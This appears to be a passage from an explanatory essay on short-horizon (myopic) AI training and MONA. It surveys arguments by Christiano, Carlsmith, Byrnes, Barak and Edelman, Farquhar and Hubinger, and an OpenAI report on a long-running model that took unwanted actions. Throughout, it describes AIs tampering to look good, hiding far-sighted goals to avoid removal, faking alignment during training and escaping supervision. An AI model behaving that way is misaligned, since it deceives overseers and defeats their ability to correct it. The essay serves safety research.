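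A numerical example shows why step 5 matters. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of an AI. Sixty tamper to look good in the first hour, 35 are honest, and 5 want something far in the future and behave well to avoid being caught. If the developer finds and removes the 60, the far-sighted share rises from 5 percent to 12.5 percent. In Christiano's own illustration, 95 percent have short-term goals and tamper, and 5 percent have long-term goals, so removing the tamperers would leave only the far-sighted ones.

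The developer in this story wanted the AI to do only short tasks. But once training includes discoveries made three months later, the episode in Carlsmith's strict sense lasts at least three months, regardless of what the engineers call an episode. Christiano tentatively guessed a 40 percent chance that tampering would become a significant problem under the training methods of the time, early enough to matter.

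Another participant thought companies would notice the harm to their business and deal with it, as they do when an employee falsifies accounts. Christiano agreed they would notice, but expected the cheapest fix to be more training on the cases they had caught, which is step 4. He thought researchers could probably find out by experiment whether a model had really stopped tampering, but the results might not be clear enough for them to agree.

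MONA avoids this mechanism as long as developers never feed late discoveries back into training. But Byrnes describes how long-term goals could develop without late punishment. An AI can better predict an overseer's verdict by forming expectations about the future, because the overseer is also thinking about the future. An AI that cares about how the project turns out might therefore earn the same rewards as one that cares only about approval, and training would reinforce either. The two AIs would behave differently only in an unusual situation, such as a chance to escape supervision.

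MONA combines short episodes with evaluators who look ahead, and Carlsmith has the same worry about this combination. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA offers no guarantee, and that an AI might use a single step to commit its later selves to a course that serves its goals.

The best reply, which Byrnes concedes, is that training still penalizes any long-term goal that reduces current reward, so such a goal survives only while pursuing it looks the same as pleasing the overseer. Barak and Edelman add that avoiding accidental long-term goals seems easier than ensuring that an AI meant to have such goals has the right ones. In an interview published in June 2026, Shah said that developers were running reinforcement learning over periods of a week at most, and that the natural prediction was that models would pursue short-term reward. His prediction fits current training better than Byrnes's does,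 but the two would be hard to tell apart by observing ordinary behavior.

### Whether someone could turn it into a long-term agent

Developers would probably put a short-sighted AI in the kind of loop that Carlsmith describes in his third reason, in which a short program prompts the AI for each step and carries it out. In Byrnes's version, people judge only a small sample of the proposed steps, and a simple script can carry out the rest.

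Carlsmith answers that the wrong command can make many powerful things dangerous, including an AI with good goals. Someone has to write the loop and give it an objective, so the danger comes from misuse or carelessness. Developers can partly address this by limiting access to the AI and reading its instructions, but neither would reveal a goal hidden in the model's weights.

Still, the loop removes much of what made the arrangement safe. The AI has learned to propose steps that would look good to an overseer. Without an overseer, nobody catches the steps that look good but aren't, and a long project may include thousands of them. A developer could have the script stop for approval before irreversible steps, but this works only if someone can tell in advance which ones they are.

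Barak and Edelman hope that developers may be able to extract short-term components from an AI with long-term goals. They note that Stockfish, a chess program designed largely by people, improved by borrowing ideas from the self-taught program AlphaZero. Christiano replied that such extraction seemed extremely difficult and that he knew of no compelling example. Borrowing an idea from AlphaZero is also much easier than separating an AI's skills from its goals.

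### Whether developers would choose it

Even a safe and fairly useful short-sighted AI would be of limited value if companies that used it lost to companies that didn't. Barak and Edelman compare a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to one run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI company to have little or no advantage, because AI should help most with work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a design or a piece of software.

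One of their reasons is that the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple one a few days ahead, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. They also cite Swedish army test scores, in which the chief executives of large companies scored lower than doctors despite earning about three times as much. They argue that if processing information were the key to running a company, chief executives would have the highest scores.

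Christiano called the argument from test scores the weakest part of the essay. Chief executives also have a great deal of experience, companies don't always choose the best candidate, and the tests measure only some kinds of ability. A reader of the essay objected to classing scientists with short-term workers. Richard Hamilton had outlined how to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman proved it. Gorenstein's program for the finite simple groups supports this objection, because people could check each theorem separately but someone had to see how the theorems fitted together.

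Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train AI on long tasks. If each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, an AI will get through 100 steps less than 1 percent of the time, so it will rarely receive a useful reward. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had succeeded mostly in games. Developers have since made it work on much longer tasks, which weakens this argument, although week-long tasks are still far shorter than year-long ones. Cursor's savings from having its strongest model do the planning also suggest that AI is useful for more than the separate pieces of a project, at least in software.

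Companies that supervise the process would give up some measured performance. Ought admitted that developers can almost always raise a system's score on any single measure by training all its parts together for that score. Systems trained this way replaced image-recognition and language-processing programs whose parts people had designed separately. By the same logic, an AI trained with MONA will nearly always earn less of the reward its developers measure than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

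The measured reward isn't always what the company wants, though. In the programming test, the model that earned less reward wrote better code. A company that expected its AI to cheat would have a selfish reason to use MONA, but it would first have to notice the cheating. Farquhar and colleagues said that MONA was probably unnecessary for the AI systems of early 2025 and recommended improving monitoring first. They would use MONA sooner where even rare hidden failures were unacceptable and the monitor might miss them.

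Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, is concerned about what happens if developers choose long-term training instead. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, he describes the danger in four steps:

1. Developers have strong economic reasons to train AI on tasks such as running a company, which reward gathering resources and power.
2. Enough of this training produces an AI that consistently pursues long-term goals.
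3. Most AI systems with long-term goals would pretend to share their developers' goals during training, so that training leaves their own goals alone.
4. Once an AI is pretending, rewards for results no longer push its goals in any direction, and they can drift arbitrarily far from what the developers wanted.

In early 2024 Hubinger gave this a 20 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic, the highest chance among the three dangers he listed. He says developers have still not really encountered it, because they have done little training on long-term goals in the real world. He thinks they are moving toward such training, and mentions Vending-Bench, a test of how well an AI runs a business over time.

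The weakest part of Hubinger's argument is the move from step 2 to step 3, since an AI trained on year-long tasks may not care what happens after the year and so have no reason to protect its goals beyond that. Hubinger wants researchers to study the question by deliberately training models this way, which would give much better evidence than his estimate.

Developers are already building AI for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, worked on the model's alignment, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. An AI can fail in these ways without caring about anything after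 its task, so the failures are stronger evidence about the risks of persistence than about lasting goals.

OpenAI kept the long-running model and strengthened its supervision, roughly as Farquhar and colleagues advised for systems that people can still monitor. They also warned that training a capable AI against an imperfect monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the behavior that survives is what the monitor can't detect. Developers can limit monitoring to finding failures and stopping runs, but they will be most tempted to train on what they find when the model is most useful.
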